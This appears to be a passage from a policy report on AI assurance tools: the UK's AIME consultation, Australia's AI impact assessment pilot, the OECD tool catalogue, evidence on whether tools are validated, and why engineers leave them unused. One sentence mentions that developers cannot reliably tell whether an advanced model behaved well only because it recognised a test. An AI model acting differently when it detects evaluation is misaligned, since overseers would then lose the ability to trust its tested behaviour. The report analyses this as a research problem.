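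Buyers wanted more proof from suppliers. The Local Government Association's *DSIT Consultation* describes English councils that struggle to check suppliers' claims about AI. The association wanted suppliers to upload evidence, with outside verification for high-risk uses, and wanted the public sector to make AIME compulsory for suppliers. DSIT had already raised the possibility of using AIME in government purchasing. Most respondents agreed that this would encourage suppliers to manage AI better, but most also thought it could harm competition by burdening small firms.

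These requests conflict. Evidence and outside checks would make the answers more reliable, but would also make the form more expensive for the small firms that already found it too hard. As a compromise, respondents suggested basing the requirements on the supplier's size or the contract's value. That would help small suppliers, but a faulty screener from a small supplier can harm an applicant as much as one from a large supplier.

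### Why the government dropped it

In February 2026 DSIT announced that it would not publish AIME. The department accepted that the scope had been too broad and that a single approach did not suit organisations of different sizes and roles. It planned simpler guidance on the basics of AI governance for small firms that deploy AI.

The feedback supports the diagnosis more strongly than the decision. DSIT reports that respondents wanted plainer words, examples, templates and separate paths. The themes it describes do not include abandoning the tool. When DSIT opened the consultation, it said on the page for its *AI Management Essentials tool* (AIME) that it would use the feedback to refine the tool.

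DSIT also pointed to existing support, including the BridgeAI adoption framework, and argued that directing organisations to resources suited to them would work better than giving them all one tool. It may be right, but it offers no evidence that several resources would serve small firms better than one questionnaire with several paths. Choosing to help only small deployers is a decision about priorities, and 65 comments on a draft could inform that decision but not settle it.

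DSIT also declined a common request to tie the tool to particular laws and standards, because these change so often. This is a reasonable worry for whoever maintains the guidance, but the small firms still have to follow the laws as they change, and DSIT had proposed the tool partly so that they wouldn't have to work out the rules by themselves.

### Twenty-one Australian agencies try a draft

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) ran the Australian pilot from September to November 2024. Staff at 21 government agencies volunteered to apply a draft "AI assurance framework" to their own uses of AI. A government taskforce had written the draft after several rounds of consultation.

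An official started with three sections on the purpose, expected benefits and main risks of a project. If every risk was low, a senior colleague could approve the assessment at that point. If any risk was medium or high, the official had to complete eight more sections on matters such as how the agency would define and measure fairness, test the system and let people challenge decisions. A lawyer and an internal governance body then had to review the project.

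According to DTA's *Context, data and rationale*, the agencies reported 43 assessments. Of these, 22 ended after the first three sections and 14 went further. The agencies did not say how far the other seven went. Only two projects were rated high risk. Sixteen agencies returned a total of 23 surveys.

| Subject | What the 23 survey responses said |
|---|---|
| Usefulness for responsible AI | 13 rated it 4 out of 5, eight rated it 3, and none gave it 5 |
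| Clarity of the questions | 16 rated them 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| New risks | 15 said the draft helped them find risks that existing processes would have missed |
| Staff involved | 12 said one to four people |
| Time to complete the document | Four said less than a day, and 16 said one to five days |

One assessment involved more than 20 officials and took over 20 working days. The figures for the whole process, including approvals, are much less clear. The survey had a single text box for two questions, how long the document took to fill in and how long the whole process took, and about half of the responses did not clearly answer the second. Most of the quick assessments also covered simple, low-risk projects, so five days is a poor guide to how long it would take to assess something like an applicant screener.

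In about 40% of the responses, officials said that completing the assessment had led to changes in the project. Evaluations of AI tools rarely include a figure like this, and it is stronger evidence of an effect than a high rating for usefulness. But the figure relies on the officials' own accounts, and the DTA doesn't describe the changes or say whether they made any system safer.

### Where the assessments stalled

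None of the 14 longer assessments was complete by the end of the pilot. DTA's *Findings and recommendations* identifies legal review as a major hurdle. Government lawyers usually need at least several weeks to give advice, and they wanted to know more precisely what they were approving. Some projects would have had to hire outside lawyers. None of the 14 projects completed legal review, so feedback on that step came mainly from reading the draft.

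In 43% of the surveys, officials also named rating risks as a difficult part of the assessment. The draft required them to judge each risk after accounting for their planned measures to reduce it, so they had to estimate both how bad the risk was and how well the measures would work. Participants said that officials "don't know what they don't know" about the harms AI can cause.

The DTA suggests that some officials may have rated risky projects as low-risk because they knew too little about AI. If so, the pilot's favourable numbers would partly hide the problem, because an official who made this mistake would have skipped the difficult sections, finished in a few days, and perhaps reported that the questions were clear. The DTA studied how people completed the assessments, not what they wrote in them, so the results can't show how often this happened. Having two people rate the same project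 separately would have been a simple check.

The pilot was also too small to settle one of its questions, whether the government needs a central body to oversee high-risk uses of AI. The DTA found no strong evidence for one, but the pilot included only two high-risk projects. The DTA says the question may be worth revisiting if such projects become more common.

### From assurance framework to impact assessment tool

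In November 2025 the DTA published the pilot's findings and renamed the draft the "AI impact assessment tool". DTA (2025) says the new name was meant to clarify that the tool supplements an agency's existing risk management and assurance rather than replaces them. The name is also more accurate, because the draft had always been a document that an official could fill in for a particular project, while "assurance framework" might suggest that completing it was enough to assure the system.

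Version 1.0 followed on 1 December 2025. Two of the changes match complaints from the pilot.

| Complaint | Pilot draft | Version of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials found it hard to judge a risk and its remedies together | Rate the risk after planned measures | Rate the risk before any new measures, and rate what remains at the end |
| Legal review held up every longer assessment | A qualified lawyer must state whether the project meets legal requirements | Identify the relevant laws, and record whether the agency has sought legal advice |

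The first change would affect how an official rates the applicant screener. Suppose an agency planned to have recruiters check every rejection. Under the pilot draft, an official could have taken that check into account, rated the risk of discrimination as low, and stopped after three sections. The official must now rate the screener without considering the planned check, and would probably have to complete the full assessment. The DTA also tells officials to choose the higher rating when they are unsure.

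The second change makes the tool easier to complete but may weaken it as a safeguard. DTA's *Internal review and next steps*, part of the pilot draft, required a named lawyer to give a verdict. In the new version, an official who sees no legal uncertainty can finish without a lawyer's verdict. An experienced official may be right to do so, but someone who doesn't recognise AI's risks may also miss a legal problem. The pilot showed that the old requirement caused delay, but it couldn't show how many unlawful projects the lawyers would have stopped, because no lawyer finished a review.

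Some participants had worried about the burden of assessing every existing use of AI. The new requirement covers only uses that meet certain criteria, such as materially influencing official decisions about people, and leaves out incidental ones such as grammar checkers. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to begin assessing the uses it covers, according to the DTA.

### Drafts from the EU, the United States and Singapore

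The European Commission ran what it called a piloting process for the European Union's assessment list for trustworthy AI. An expert group appointed by the Commission published a draft in April 2019, collected feedback in the second half of that year, and released a revised list in July 2020. More than 350 people and organisations took part, but this figure doesn't show how many tried the list on real systems, because the process included an open survey and an online forum as well as detailed interviews with organisations.

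NIST published draft guidelines in July 2024 on preventing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, and a second draft in January 2025 after more than 70 experts had commented. The first draft was mainly for the companies that develop such models, and the second added practices for other organisations in the supply chain. This change distinguishes between builders and users, a distinction that respondents found missing from AIME.

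The Starter Kit gained a section on bias after Singapore's public consultation. Respondents may have asked for it, or the drafters may have already planned it. To trace a change to a comment, an outsider needs the comment, both versions of the text and the drafters' reason for the change.

### Who comments, and what happens to the comments

People who answer consultations usually have time and an interest in the subject, and some have a stake in the result. CIPL's members include companies that AI regulation would affect. ICAEW said chartered accountants could advise small firms on completing AIME, which would be useful but would also bring its members work. These interests don't make the comments wrong, and both organisations found real faults. But small business owners who gave up on AIME early probably didn't respond to the consultation.

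The Australian agencies were volunteers too, and most had little time for an optional exercise. Participants said urgent work had taken priority, and five of the 21 agencies returned no survey. The agencies that responded may have had simpler projects or more interest in AI governance.

It is hard to tell how many engineers took part in either exercise. DSIT lists businesses, trade associations, professional bodies, researchers and legal services among its respondents, but doesn't report their occupations. One of the six BCS members came from its software testing group. DSIT's list includes no organisation that represents people assessed by AI systems, and the Australian pilot gathered feedback from government staff. A rejected job applicant could say whether the employer's complaints process is easy to find, though they may know little about risk registers.

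The DTA was more open than DSIT about its evidence. It published the number of assessments, the survey results and a list of limitations, and readers can compare the pilot draft with the final tool. DSIT summarised opinion with phrases such as "several respondents" and "a number of responses", so readers can't tell whether five or fifty of the 65 wanted separate paths. With only 65 responses, DSIT could have published a table of every comment and the decision on it, like those that technical standards committees often keep.

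DSIT could have run a better trial of AIME with few people, by watching eight small firms fill in the draft for a product they had bought and noting where they stopped. If 30% of small firms would have trouble with a particular question, the chance that at least one of eight would do so is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. To learn whether the tool changed anything, DSIT could have asked ICAEW's small firms six months later whether they had written the AI policy they said they would consider.

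## How many practical tools are there, and how many have been shown to work?

Few tools for responsible AI get even the modest trial that the Australian agencies gave theirs. One public catalogue lists close to a thousand tools, but it includes almost anything that might make AI more trustworthy. Researchers still complain of a shortage because they want tools with instructions for a particular person and evidence that following them helps. The most detailed review found 82 tools whose makers mentioned checking them in any way, and attempts to show that a tool improved a real AI system are much rarer.

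### What a catalogue of 939 entries contains

One of the largest collections is the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It once had more than 1,000 entries, but a review removed some, leaving 939 on 31 July 2025, according to *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025) by the research network RAi UK.

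The OECD counts "almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy" as a tool, including software, staff workshops, guidelines and standards. Anyone can submit one to its catalogue. A program also collects popular AI projects from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. ChatGPT labels these projects by purpose, lifecycle stage and intended user, and then someone reviews the labels. The OECD measures popularity by how often people have copied or bookmarked a project, but it gives the cut-off as the top 1% in one place and the top 10% in another. It removes entries that nobody updates for two years.

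None of these rules requires evidence that a tool works. The OECD says its staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but it also says in a disclaimer that it has not vetted or endorsed the tools. Both statements can be true if staff check a tool's description but not the tool itself. A listing is therefore not a recommendation, though users can add accounts of their own experience with a tool.

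The OECD added at least 20 entries to its catalogue between 12 October and 12 November 2026. One is a beginner's program that takes a table of decisions, works out the approval rate for each group and reports the gap. The employer with the applicant screener needs exactly this. Another is a set of nine principles for using AI in cybersecurity, from the organisation CREST. A separate entry is a charter whose signatories promise to support those principles. The OECD's additions from June 2026 include Amazon Nova Premier, an AI model, and software that detects unusual water use in Amazon's buildings. The catalogue also includes standards, and Khullar's *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue* describes how a British database supplies them.

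### The count falls as the definition tightens

Earlier collections had the same mixture. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, gathered 390 tools for auditing AI between August 2022 and September 2023. Of these, 75, or nearly a fifth, were statements of principles.

Berman and colleagues found 243 candidates in late 2022 and rejected 98 of them, or 40%. They judged 35 to be mathematical methods that needed more work before practitioners could use them, 17 to be high-level frameworks, and 15 to be ideas without an instrument. Another 14 only provided information, and seven were obsolete, missing or available only under a commercial licence. The rest were organisations or had no declared connection with responsible AI.

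RAND's *Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI* (May 2024), commissioned by the British government, identified over 230 tools in the UK and the US alone. The American tools tended to be technical and the British ones procedural. RAND found limited evidence that anyone had formally assessed the tools.

Even a long list of tools can lack what a particular user needs. In Ojewale and colleagues' collection, 184 tools helped auditors set or manage standards and 116 helped them measure performance, but only 43 helped them discover harms and two helped them communicate results. (The paper's summary table gives slightly higher figures for most categories.) The employer could easily find code to calculate a selection ratio, but much less to help it learn what rejected applicants object to or explain the ratio to them.

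Ojewale and colleagues also interviewed 35 people who audit AI or build audit tools. Many had adapted existing tools or written their own. One interviewee who worked in journalism almost always had to build custom programs to collect data from websites, and these broke "all the time".

### From 1,313 papers to 82 tools

Kuehnert and colleagues searched for tools with instructions for a particular person at a particular stage. They combined terms such as "AI governance", "AI assurance" and "responsible AI auditing", then repeated the searches with "machine learning" in place of "AI". For each combination, they took the top 100 papers from Google Scholar and from Scopus, an index of research. This produced 1,313 different papers, including five earlier reviews whose tools they added to the list.

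Many of the papers were about using AI for some other job, such as auditing company accounts. Removing these left 416. Kuehnert and colleagues then kept those with a concrete method, such as code, a questionnaire or a detailed guide, if they could tell who should use it or which stage it addressed. That left 226 tools.

For 82 of the 226 (36.3%), they found some evidence that the makers had checked whether people could use the tool or whether it worked. For the other 144 they found none. (Their paper gives this second number as 151, but its percentage, 63.7%, matches 144.)

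The table shows which lifecycle stages the 82 tools address. Many address more than one.

| Stage | Share of the 82 tools |
|---|---|
| Value proposition | 17% |
| Problem formulation | 33% |
| Data collection | 50% |
| Data processing | 54% |
| Statistical modelling | 60% |
| Testing | 48% |
| Validation | 51% |
| Deployment | 23% |
| Monitoring | 27% |

The tools are spread just as unevenly across roles. Developers are addressed by 78% of them and designers by 54%, compared with 18% for leaders, 11% for end-users and 10% for the people the system affects. Many tools address both deployers and developers.

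Only three of the 82 tools cover both the decision to build a system and its monitoring after release. Two of those cover all nine stages: the US Government Accountability Office's framework and the fairness checklist that Madaio and colleagues developed with practitioners. None of the tools helps end-users at the first stage, when a recruiter, for example, could still say that a screener would be no use. Only Microsoft's Community Jury gives affected people a say at that stage. Many of the other tools for affected people help only after release, such as a browser extension that lets people see who may be targeting them with political advertisements.

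These shares show where researchers have put their effort, which may not be where engineers most need help. One good procedure for deciding whether to build a system could be more useful than forty for cleaning data. The classification also sorts tools by subject rather than by when people use them. A model card counts under statistical modelling although its readers mostly need it later, so the 23% understates the reading material available to deployers. The review found few monitoring tools, but there are probably more now. The OECD's additions in 2026 include OpenGuardrails, a protocol for checking an AI agent's requests and responses as it works.

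### What counted as a check

The 36.3% figure depends on how Kuehnert and colleagues selected works. They excluded very general works, which was necessary to keep principles out, and very narrow ones, such as tools for a single type of model at one stage. Narrow technical methods are often the easiest to test by experiment, so excluding them may have lowered the share of tools with evidence. The listed search terms also don't include "benchmark", "red teaming" or "language model". The review included PyRIT, but it probably missed many of the test harnesses and scanners that an engineer working with a purchased model would use.

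A tool also counted as unvalidated if its own documentation mentioned no check, even if other researchers tested it later. Kuehnert and colleagues argue that busy organisations are unlikely to look for those later studies. This is a fair point, but other researchers may still have tested some of the 144 tools.

However, Kuehnert and colleagues set a low standard for validation. An invented case study or a test of the code was enough. They counted model cards as validated because of two case studies that they themselves call hypothetical. One example in their table of validated tools is a literature review, one of the five from which they had collected tools.

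Two of the researchers separately labelled a small subset of tools to see whether they agreed. They agreed on stages (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) and on roles (0.82). The researchers give no agreement figure for validation, the label used to calculate the 36.3%.

The figure could therefore be too high or too low, and there is no good way to tell which. It measures how many published tools come with anything resembling a test. The share that improve AI systems could be much lower.

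### Usable, effective and sound

Berman and colleagues examined evaluations of 27 tools, reported in 37 publications. Their results show what an evaluation usually involves, but can't be used to estimate percentages for all tools, because the researchers picked the tools for variety. Typically, one person works alone with the tool, often on a public dataset such as the COMPAS records or 1994 US census data. Evaluators often recruit participants through their own contacts, and sometimes entirely from the technology company where the evaluators work.

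In one such study, almost half of the participants, relying only on the tool, could not correctly interpret what a model had done. But a study of this kind can't show what happens when an engineer finds a problem and a manager wants to release the product anyway. Berman and colleagues distinguish efficacy (whether a tool can work under ideal conditions) from effectiveness (whether it makes a difference when people use it). Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness. Two of these four described trials of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops.

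Ease of use can work against a tool's purpose. A study comparing an automated tool with an interactive one noted that automation saves time but may leave users understanding less, because they explore less. A tool meant to make engineers stop and think may need to slow them down, and would then do badly in a usability test.

The newest review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), finds the same kind of evidence in 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews and two used controlled experiments. Many of the studies describe how people work and don't evaluate a tool. The review also left out evaluations without human participants, so other experiments on tools exist. Even so, researchers have rarely used controlled experiments, which are the most direct way to find out whether a tool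 changes what practitioners do.

Deng and colleagues find that companies now use toolkits, guidelines and documentation more widely than before, but RAi UK sees little evidence that any tools in the OECD's catalogue are widely used. Perhaps a few well-known toolkits account for most of the growth and hundreds of others have almost no users. Berman and colleagues tried to choose widely adopted tools, but found no sign of use for seven of their 27.

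A tool can be easy to use and change what a team does, yet still give bad advice. In *Risky Analysis*, a report from the non-profit World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined 18 tools, focusing on those that governments and international bodies publish or promote. Seven mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that Kaye and Dixon consider unsuitable for many AI systems: the four-fifths rule, and SHAP and LIME, two methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's output. At least 12 items in the OECD's catalogue did the same.

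The employer with the screener at least used the four-fifths rule for its original purpose, American hiring. A bank that applies the same threshold to loans in another country doesn't have that justification. Even in hiring, Burrows, then chair of the EEOC, said in 2023 that it was "worrisome" when vendors suggested that meeting the 80% benchmark was enough.

Kaye and Dixon's count includes tools that only mention a measure, so at most seven of the 18 gave bad advice of this kind. But the problem also affects software that works as designed. AI Fairness 360 is on Kuehnert and colleagues' list of validated tools, and it includes a data-correction method that draws on research using the 80% benchmark. Testing the code can show that the method calculates correctly, but not whether the benchmark suits the product.

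### Does the shortage show a gap between principles and practice?

People often infer a gap between AI principles and practice from the lack of tested tools. They argue that nobody knows how to carry out the principles, because anyone who knew would have written down the method and shown that it worked, and hardly anyone has.

The conclusion follows only if ignorance is the reason for the shortage. Tools might also be missing because nobody will pay for trials, few organisations want the tools, or people disagree about what the principle means. These explanations lead to different predictions, which an experiment could help to test.

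| Reason for the shortage | What we would expect to see | A possible experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how to carry out the principle | Well-funded teams with willing users try and still fail | Pay several teams to build a test for the same property, and see whether the scores predict faults that appear later |
| Nobody pays for trials | Many untested tools turn out to work | Pick 30 untested tools at random and pay for trials |
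| Few organisations want the tools | Makers test their tools once customers insist on evidence | Require evidence in a random half of a government's AI purchases |
| People disagree about the principle | Competent teams build good tests of different things | Ask some teams to test for "fairness" and others for equal selection rates, and compare how closely each set of results agrees |

There is already some evidence on cost. Suppose that 40% of teams release a product with a serious fault, and that a tool would reduce this to 30%. A randomised trial with the customary 80% chance of detecting the difference would need:

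teams per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

That makes about 700 teams in all. If the tool halved the fault rate to 20%, the trial would still need about 160 teams. In Deng and colleagues' review, the interview studies averaged 27 participants and the workshop studies 12. The years-long randomised study that Kim and colleagues would like for their own procedure is far beyond what most research teams can afford.

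Companies are also hard to recruit. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) reports that a survey sent to 40 companies working on autonomous driving received nine replies, two of them incomplete. Companies would have to do much more for a trial than for a survey. RAi UK describes a team that built a toolkit to help small firms meet transparency rules but could not keep updating it as the law changed. The team hoped to try a chatbot version with 20 to 30 firms if it could get funding.

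A shortage of money can't fully explain why published trials are scarce, because 15 of the 27 tools in Berman and colleagues' sample came from industry. Large technology companies could pay for trials of their own toolkits. They may have run some and kept the results private, or they may have seen little to gain from running them.

The second possibility fits what is known about demand. DSIT studied the British assurance market in 2024 through a survey, interviews and focus groups. According to RAi UK, the department concluded that demand was limited by customers' poor understanding of AI's risks, of the rules and of the value of assurance. If customers don't ask for evidence, a maker has little reason to produce it. In that case, there would still be a gap between principles and practice, even though engineers might know how to close it.

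Disagreement also plays a part. The team that built the transparency toolkit found that "transparency" meant very different things in different sectors, so it asked each firm to decide what the word meant for its own work. One auditor whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed was nervous about laws that require audits without defining them, and asked, "What are we auditing for?" Engineers already know how to calculate both selection rates and equal opportunity for the applicant screener, but the employer hasn't chosen between them and can't get that decision from another tool.

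Some problems with the most advanced models are better explained by developers not knowing how to solve them. These developers have money, a strong interest in avoiding deceptive models, and a fairly clear idea of what deception is, but they still can't reliably tell whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. The argument from the scarcity of tools is therefore sound for some principles and weak for others, and you can't tell which from a total count of tools.

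Recording the existing evidence would be cheaper than running any of these experiments. The US Department of Education runs the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews studies of teaching methods against common standards so that schools can see which methods have good support. Berman and colleagues suggest that people working on responsible AI could learn from it, though they warn that too narrow a focus on evaluation can discourage new ideas. The OECD could start by adding a field to each entry in its catalogue that states who has tested the tool, on what, and with what result. The field would be empty for many entries, and an engineer choosing between tools would want to know that.

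## Why do engineers leave available tools unused?

An engineer can know of a tool, have evidence that it works, and still not use it. To find out why tools go unused, researchers usually interview people, who give five main reasons: they didn't know the tool existed, it didn't fit their product, they lacked the time to use it or the authority to act on the result, nobody asked for the result, or they expected the tool to be out of date soon. Interviews are a poor way to rank these reasons, because someone who has never opened a toolkit may find it easier to say that it doesn't suit the product than that their manager wouldn't care.

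### Finding a tool and choosing one

Lack of awareness probably explains less of why engineers leave tools unused than it used to. In early studies of fairness toolkits, including one by Lee and Singh in 2021 and one led by Deng in 2022, many participants had never used such tools or even heard of them, according to a later review by Deng and colleagues. In studies published since 2023, many participants were already using toolkits such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 and adapting them to their own work. Some of this growth may reflect a change in whom researchers interviewed, since at least one later study was of specialists in AI fairness. Five of the nine reviewers also work at Microsoft, where Fairlearn began.

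In 2022 the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) published its Industry Temperature Check, a study of what helps and hinders AI assurance in recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles. The study drew on roundtables, interviews, a symposium and an online survey. CDEI's *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022) reports a "notable desire for signposted guidance", which CDEI planned to meet with a collection of case studies.

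Signposts help people who don't know what tools exist, but many engineers now know of plenty and can't tell which to use. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews, held between February and May 2025, with 19 people who build products on language models. One had found many evaluation frameworks but complained that they were "all academic and none of them have been tested in product". Their team couldn't tell which was best, so it built its own.

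Searching for tools also takes time that a manager has to approve. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) examines how practitioners measure harms such as stereotyping and demeaning language. One participant found it hard to "get the time allotted to go and find the resources that probably exist". This engineer would count as unaware of the tools because the schedule left too little time to look for them.

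### Tools that don't fit the product

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, and more than 100 of them report that guidance and tools are too abstract for everyday engineering. Practitioners also want tools made for their own field. For example, a hospital needs to follow clinical guidelines, while a bank has to work with legal definitions of discrimination and limits on collecting demographic data.

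A tool can also suit the product but require knowledge that the user lacks. In the 2022 study of fairness toolkits, some participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex. If an employer did this with its applicant screener, the data would still contain the home address and other clues, and the selection ratio would be harder to calculate. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in the toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair.

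The standard tools are especially poorly suited to products built on language models. None of the 19 people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed used a comprehensive benchmark suite to evaluate a product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless". Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying the system and judging the output by feel. Seventeen collected feedback from users, and 15 worked with experts such as lawyers.

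Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found much the same for AI agents. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in use or on trial between April and November 2025. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected outputs and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring, and comparing two versions in live use. Teams in regulated fields had no public data to test on, and some spent months collecting and labelling their own. One supplier of voice agents customised its product so heavily for each client that a standard benchmark made no sense.

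Human review was the most common evaluation method among the 31 survey respondents who described theirs. Of these, 74% relied on human reviewers, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules, with many combining several methods. With so few answers, the true share relying on human reviewers could be anywhere from about 57% to 86% even if the sample were random, and the respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own networks.

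van der Maden and colleagues regard vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable software, which researchers should support rather than try to replace. That is convincing for qualities such as humour or tone, which resist measurement. It is less so for fairness, because nobody can see the difference between selection rates of 40% and 30% by reading a few dozen decisions. Builders' instincts can also fail on tone. One very small team had noticed nothing wrong with its training chatbot until a young Black woman told them it was patronising.

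Company rules are a further obstacle. Participants in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* mentioned security problems with public tools and requirements to use only datasets with approved licences. Teams building agents also avoid outside software, and assurance tools have to overcome the same resistance. In 17 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, engineers wrote their own code instead of using a published framework, sometimes because company policy prohibited certain outside libraries. In the survey, however, 61% did use a framework.

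### Scores that don't say what to fix

Seventeen of the 19 people in van der Maden and colleagues' study had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One described getting a score of 4.6 out of ten without knowing what had caused it. Another asked, "Which dials do I change?"

The difficulty comes from the number of parts. Suppose the screener has six that might be at fault, including the code that extracts text, the instructions, the model and the cut-off score, and the engineer has one alternative setting for each. Trying every combination takes 2⁶ = 64 runs, or 19,200 decisions with a test set of 300 CVs. Changing one part at a time takes only seven runs, including the original, but can miss a fault that appears only when two parts interact. The component testing that Singapore's Starter Kit recommends helps with this, but an engineer using a library that returns a selection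 ratio of 0.75 has to do all of this work.

One data scientist had found a partial remedy. The team listed what it didn't want to happen, turned the list into requirements, and linked every test to a requirement. A failed test then showed which requirement the product didn't meet, though not necessarily which part of the product was responsible.

### Too little time and no power to stop a release

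More than 120 of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. People who test for bias often have to work within deadlines and budgets set by product teams. Participants in studies from 2024 and 2025 said these constraints had limited them to superficial checks.

Rich companies have similar problems. Nahar and colleagues studied Microsoft using 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. According to a summary by van der Maden and colleagues, manual testing took up 76.6% of teams' effort, and only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms.

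Even a team with time to test may be unable to act on the result, and engineers who have seen this happen have little reason to run the next test. A specialist at a large company asked colleagues what they would do if their product scored 0.5 for groundedness, which measures how much its answers are based on the documents it retrieved. The best answer was that they would "monitor for trends". When the specialist asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered. Another interviewee described what happens when teams find problems late in development: "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later."

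### Nobody asks for the result

Companies mostly build agents to save work. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 80% of respondents gave higher productivity as a reason, and 12% mentioned reducing risk. Technical performance, which includes reliability, was the main development challenge for 38%, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

Customer demand can change this. Deng and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which work on explaining a model's decisions gained support inside companies once customers visibly wanted it. Practitioners try to persuade managers by appealing to long-term profit and reputation, but many told researchers that this tends to produce superficial compliance. Fear of regulation also works, particularly in companies that already have legal and compliance departments.

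The Responsible AI UK network held an online workshop on 10 April 2025 where researchers, toolkit makers and government officials discussed why organisations don't adopt toolkits. Its white paper on the workshop, published that October, concludes that most toolkits are not truly driven by demand. Their makers often want to advance responsible AI but have little contact with the intended users. When makers do ask users what they need, the answers can be so vague that the makers have to guess.

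The workshop also found that toolkit makers gather little feedback and rarely show what they did with it. An engineer who reports that a questionnaire takes too long may never learn whether anyone shortened it. Participants thought people would contribute more if they could see the changes their comments had prompted.

This account is informed opinion. The white paper doesn't report how many participants held each view, and it doesn't include a survey of companies that had rejected a toolkit. Its contributors include several toolkit makers and an employee of Infosys, which publishes a toolkit. RAi UK also exempts the two toolkit projects it funded from its criticism that makers neglect users. Still, toolkit makers had little to gain by admitting that demand for toolkits is weak, so that part of their account is more credible.

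### Prompt cards at Kainos

One of those two projects, RAKE, gave managers at the software firm Kainos a pack of cards covering 16 aspects of responsible innovation, each with questions to consider and suggested actions. The universities of Nottingham, Oxford and Warwick ran RAKE with Kainos. The researchers first assessed what the firm's delivery managers, who run its projects, already knew about responsible innovation. The managers then used the cards in their projects and answered a weekly survey for eight weeks.

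The managers generally liked the cards. Handling a physical card engaged people more than reading points on a board, and the questions led teams to ask whether AI was right for the job at all, which few other tools prompt teams to consider. The managers also named the extra time and uncertainty about how some clients would react as obstacles. Kainos concluded that the approach might not speed projects up but could lead to better results overall.

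RAi UK's account omits the number of managers and survey responses, and it describes no comparison group or measurement of the finished products. Kainos was a partner in the project, and the cards came from earlier research at Nottingham, so both organisations had reason to hope for a good result. The study also provides little evidence about adoption, because researchers brought the cards to the managers and then asked about them every week, which reminded the managers to use them. Counting the managers who still used the cards six months after the last survey would be a better test of adoption.

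RAKE's next step was to work with Kainos on a toolkit that puts each question at the right point in a project's normal schedule. That might reduce the extra time but wouldn't reassure a nervous client.

### Will the tool still be there next year?

Participants in the RAi UK workshop said that companies hesitate to invest in a toolkit when a new model or a change in the law could soon make it obsolete. This concern has some basis. In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) found that 53% of the fairness tool projects they examined on GitHub became inactive within three years. Overall, 32.2% were still active, 62.7% were inactive, and the owners had closed the other 5.1% to changes. These percentages are approximate, because the paper variously gives the number of tools as 50, 61 and 62, but the percentages fit a total of 59.

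Projects from companies and other non-academic organisations were the most stable. An engineer can reduce the risk of relying on an abandoned tool by checking who maintains it and when they last updated it. Mim and colleagues don't compare fairness tools with other free software, which developers also often abandon.

Abandonment matters more for some tools than for others. An unmaintained library can still divide one selection rate by another, provided it runs on current versions of its dependencies, but an unmaintained scanner will lack the newest attacks. Tests that teams write themselves also become outdated. Pan and colleagues found that prompts and evaluations become tied to a particular model's behaviour, and that some teams keep running an old model because its replacement would break their system.

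Neither Mim and colleagues nor the workshop measured how often this worry stops anyone from adopting a tool. People may sometimes give it as a respectable excuse when they have other reasons for not using one.

### Small firms

All of these problems are harder for small firms. A tool that takes 40 hours to learn uses 20% of a week's working time at a five-person firm, but only 0.2% at a firm of 500. RAi UK adds that small firms struggle to justify the cost when they can't estimate what compliance is worth, and small firms that tried the British government's AIME questionnaire had similar doubts. Investors in start-ups may also see no benefit in responsible practice, since most start-ups fail and their founders expect to take risks.

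*Building Trustworthy AI Solutions* (Crockett, Colyer and colleagues, 2021) reports very low uptake of toolkits among small and medium-sized firms and attributes it mainly to a lack of knowledge, skills and resources. The study consulted these firms at two events and had experts assess 77 toolkits against 33 criteria. The toolkits offered few examples of practical use and little guidance on how to apply them, and none met every criterion for a small firm. The consultation was small, and one discussion, with 18 people, also included members of Parliament and representatives of Visa, so the views it gathered weren't only those of small firms.

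Crockett and colleagues also ranked the toolkits to help small firms choose. Toolkits that cover more criteria rank higher, but they aren't necessarily more useful. A firm with a day to spare might do better with a short tool that covers one relevant risk well.

Some small teams make their own tools. A designer at a firm of fewer than five people building a creative-writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, read the replies aloud, and scored each out of ten in a huge spreadsheet to find which prompt worked best. To replace that spreadsheet, a published tool would have to be both cheaper and better.

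### Tools that became routine

Deng and colleagues' review includes several cases in which a tool became part of normal work. Fairness testing became "habitual" for some developers, especially where their organisations explicitly supported learning and using the toolkits. Managers at some companies began to consider good documentation for continuous evaluation when judging employees' performance, and people kept producing it although it was laborious. Fairness checklists were rarely part of daily work in 2020, but data scientists and product managers in a 2024 study rewrote the items on one and built them into tools they already used.

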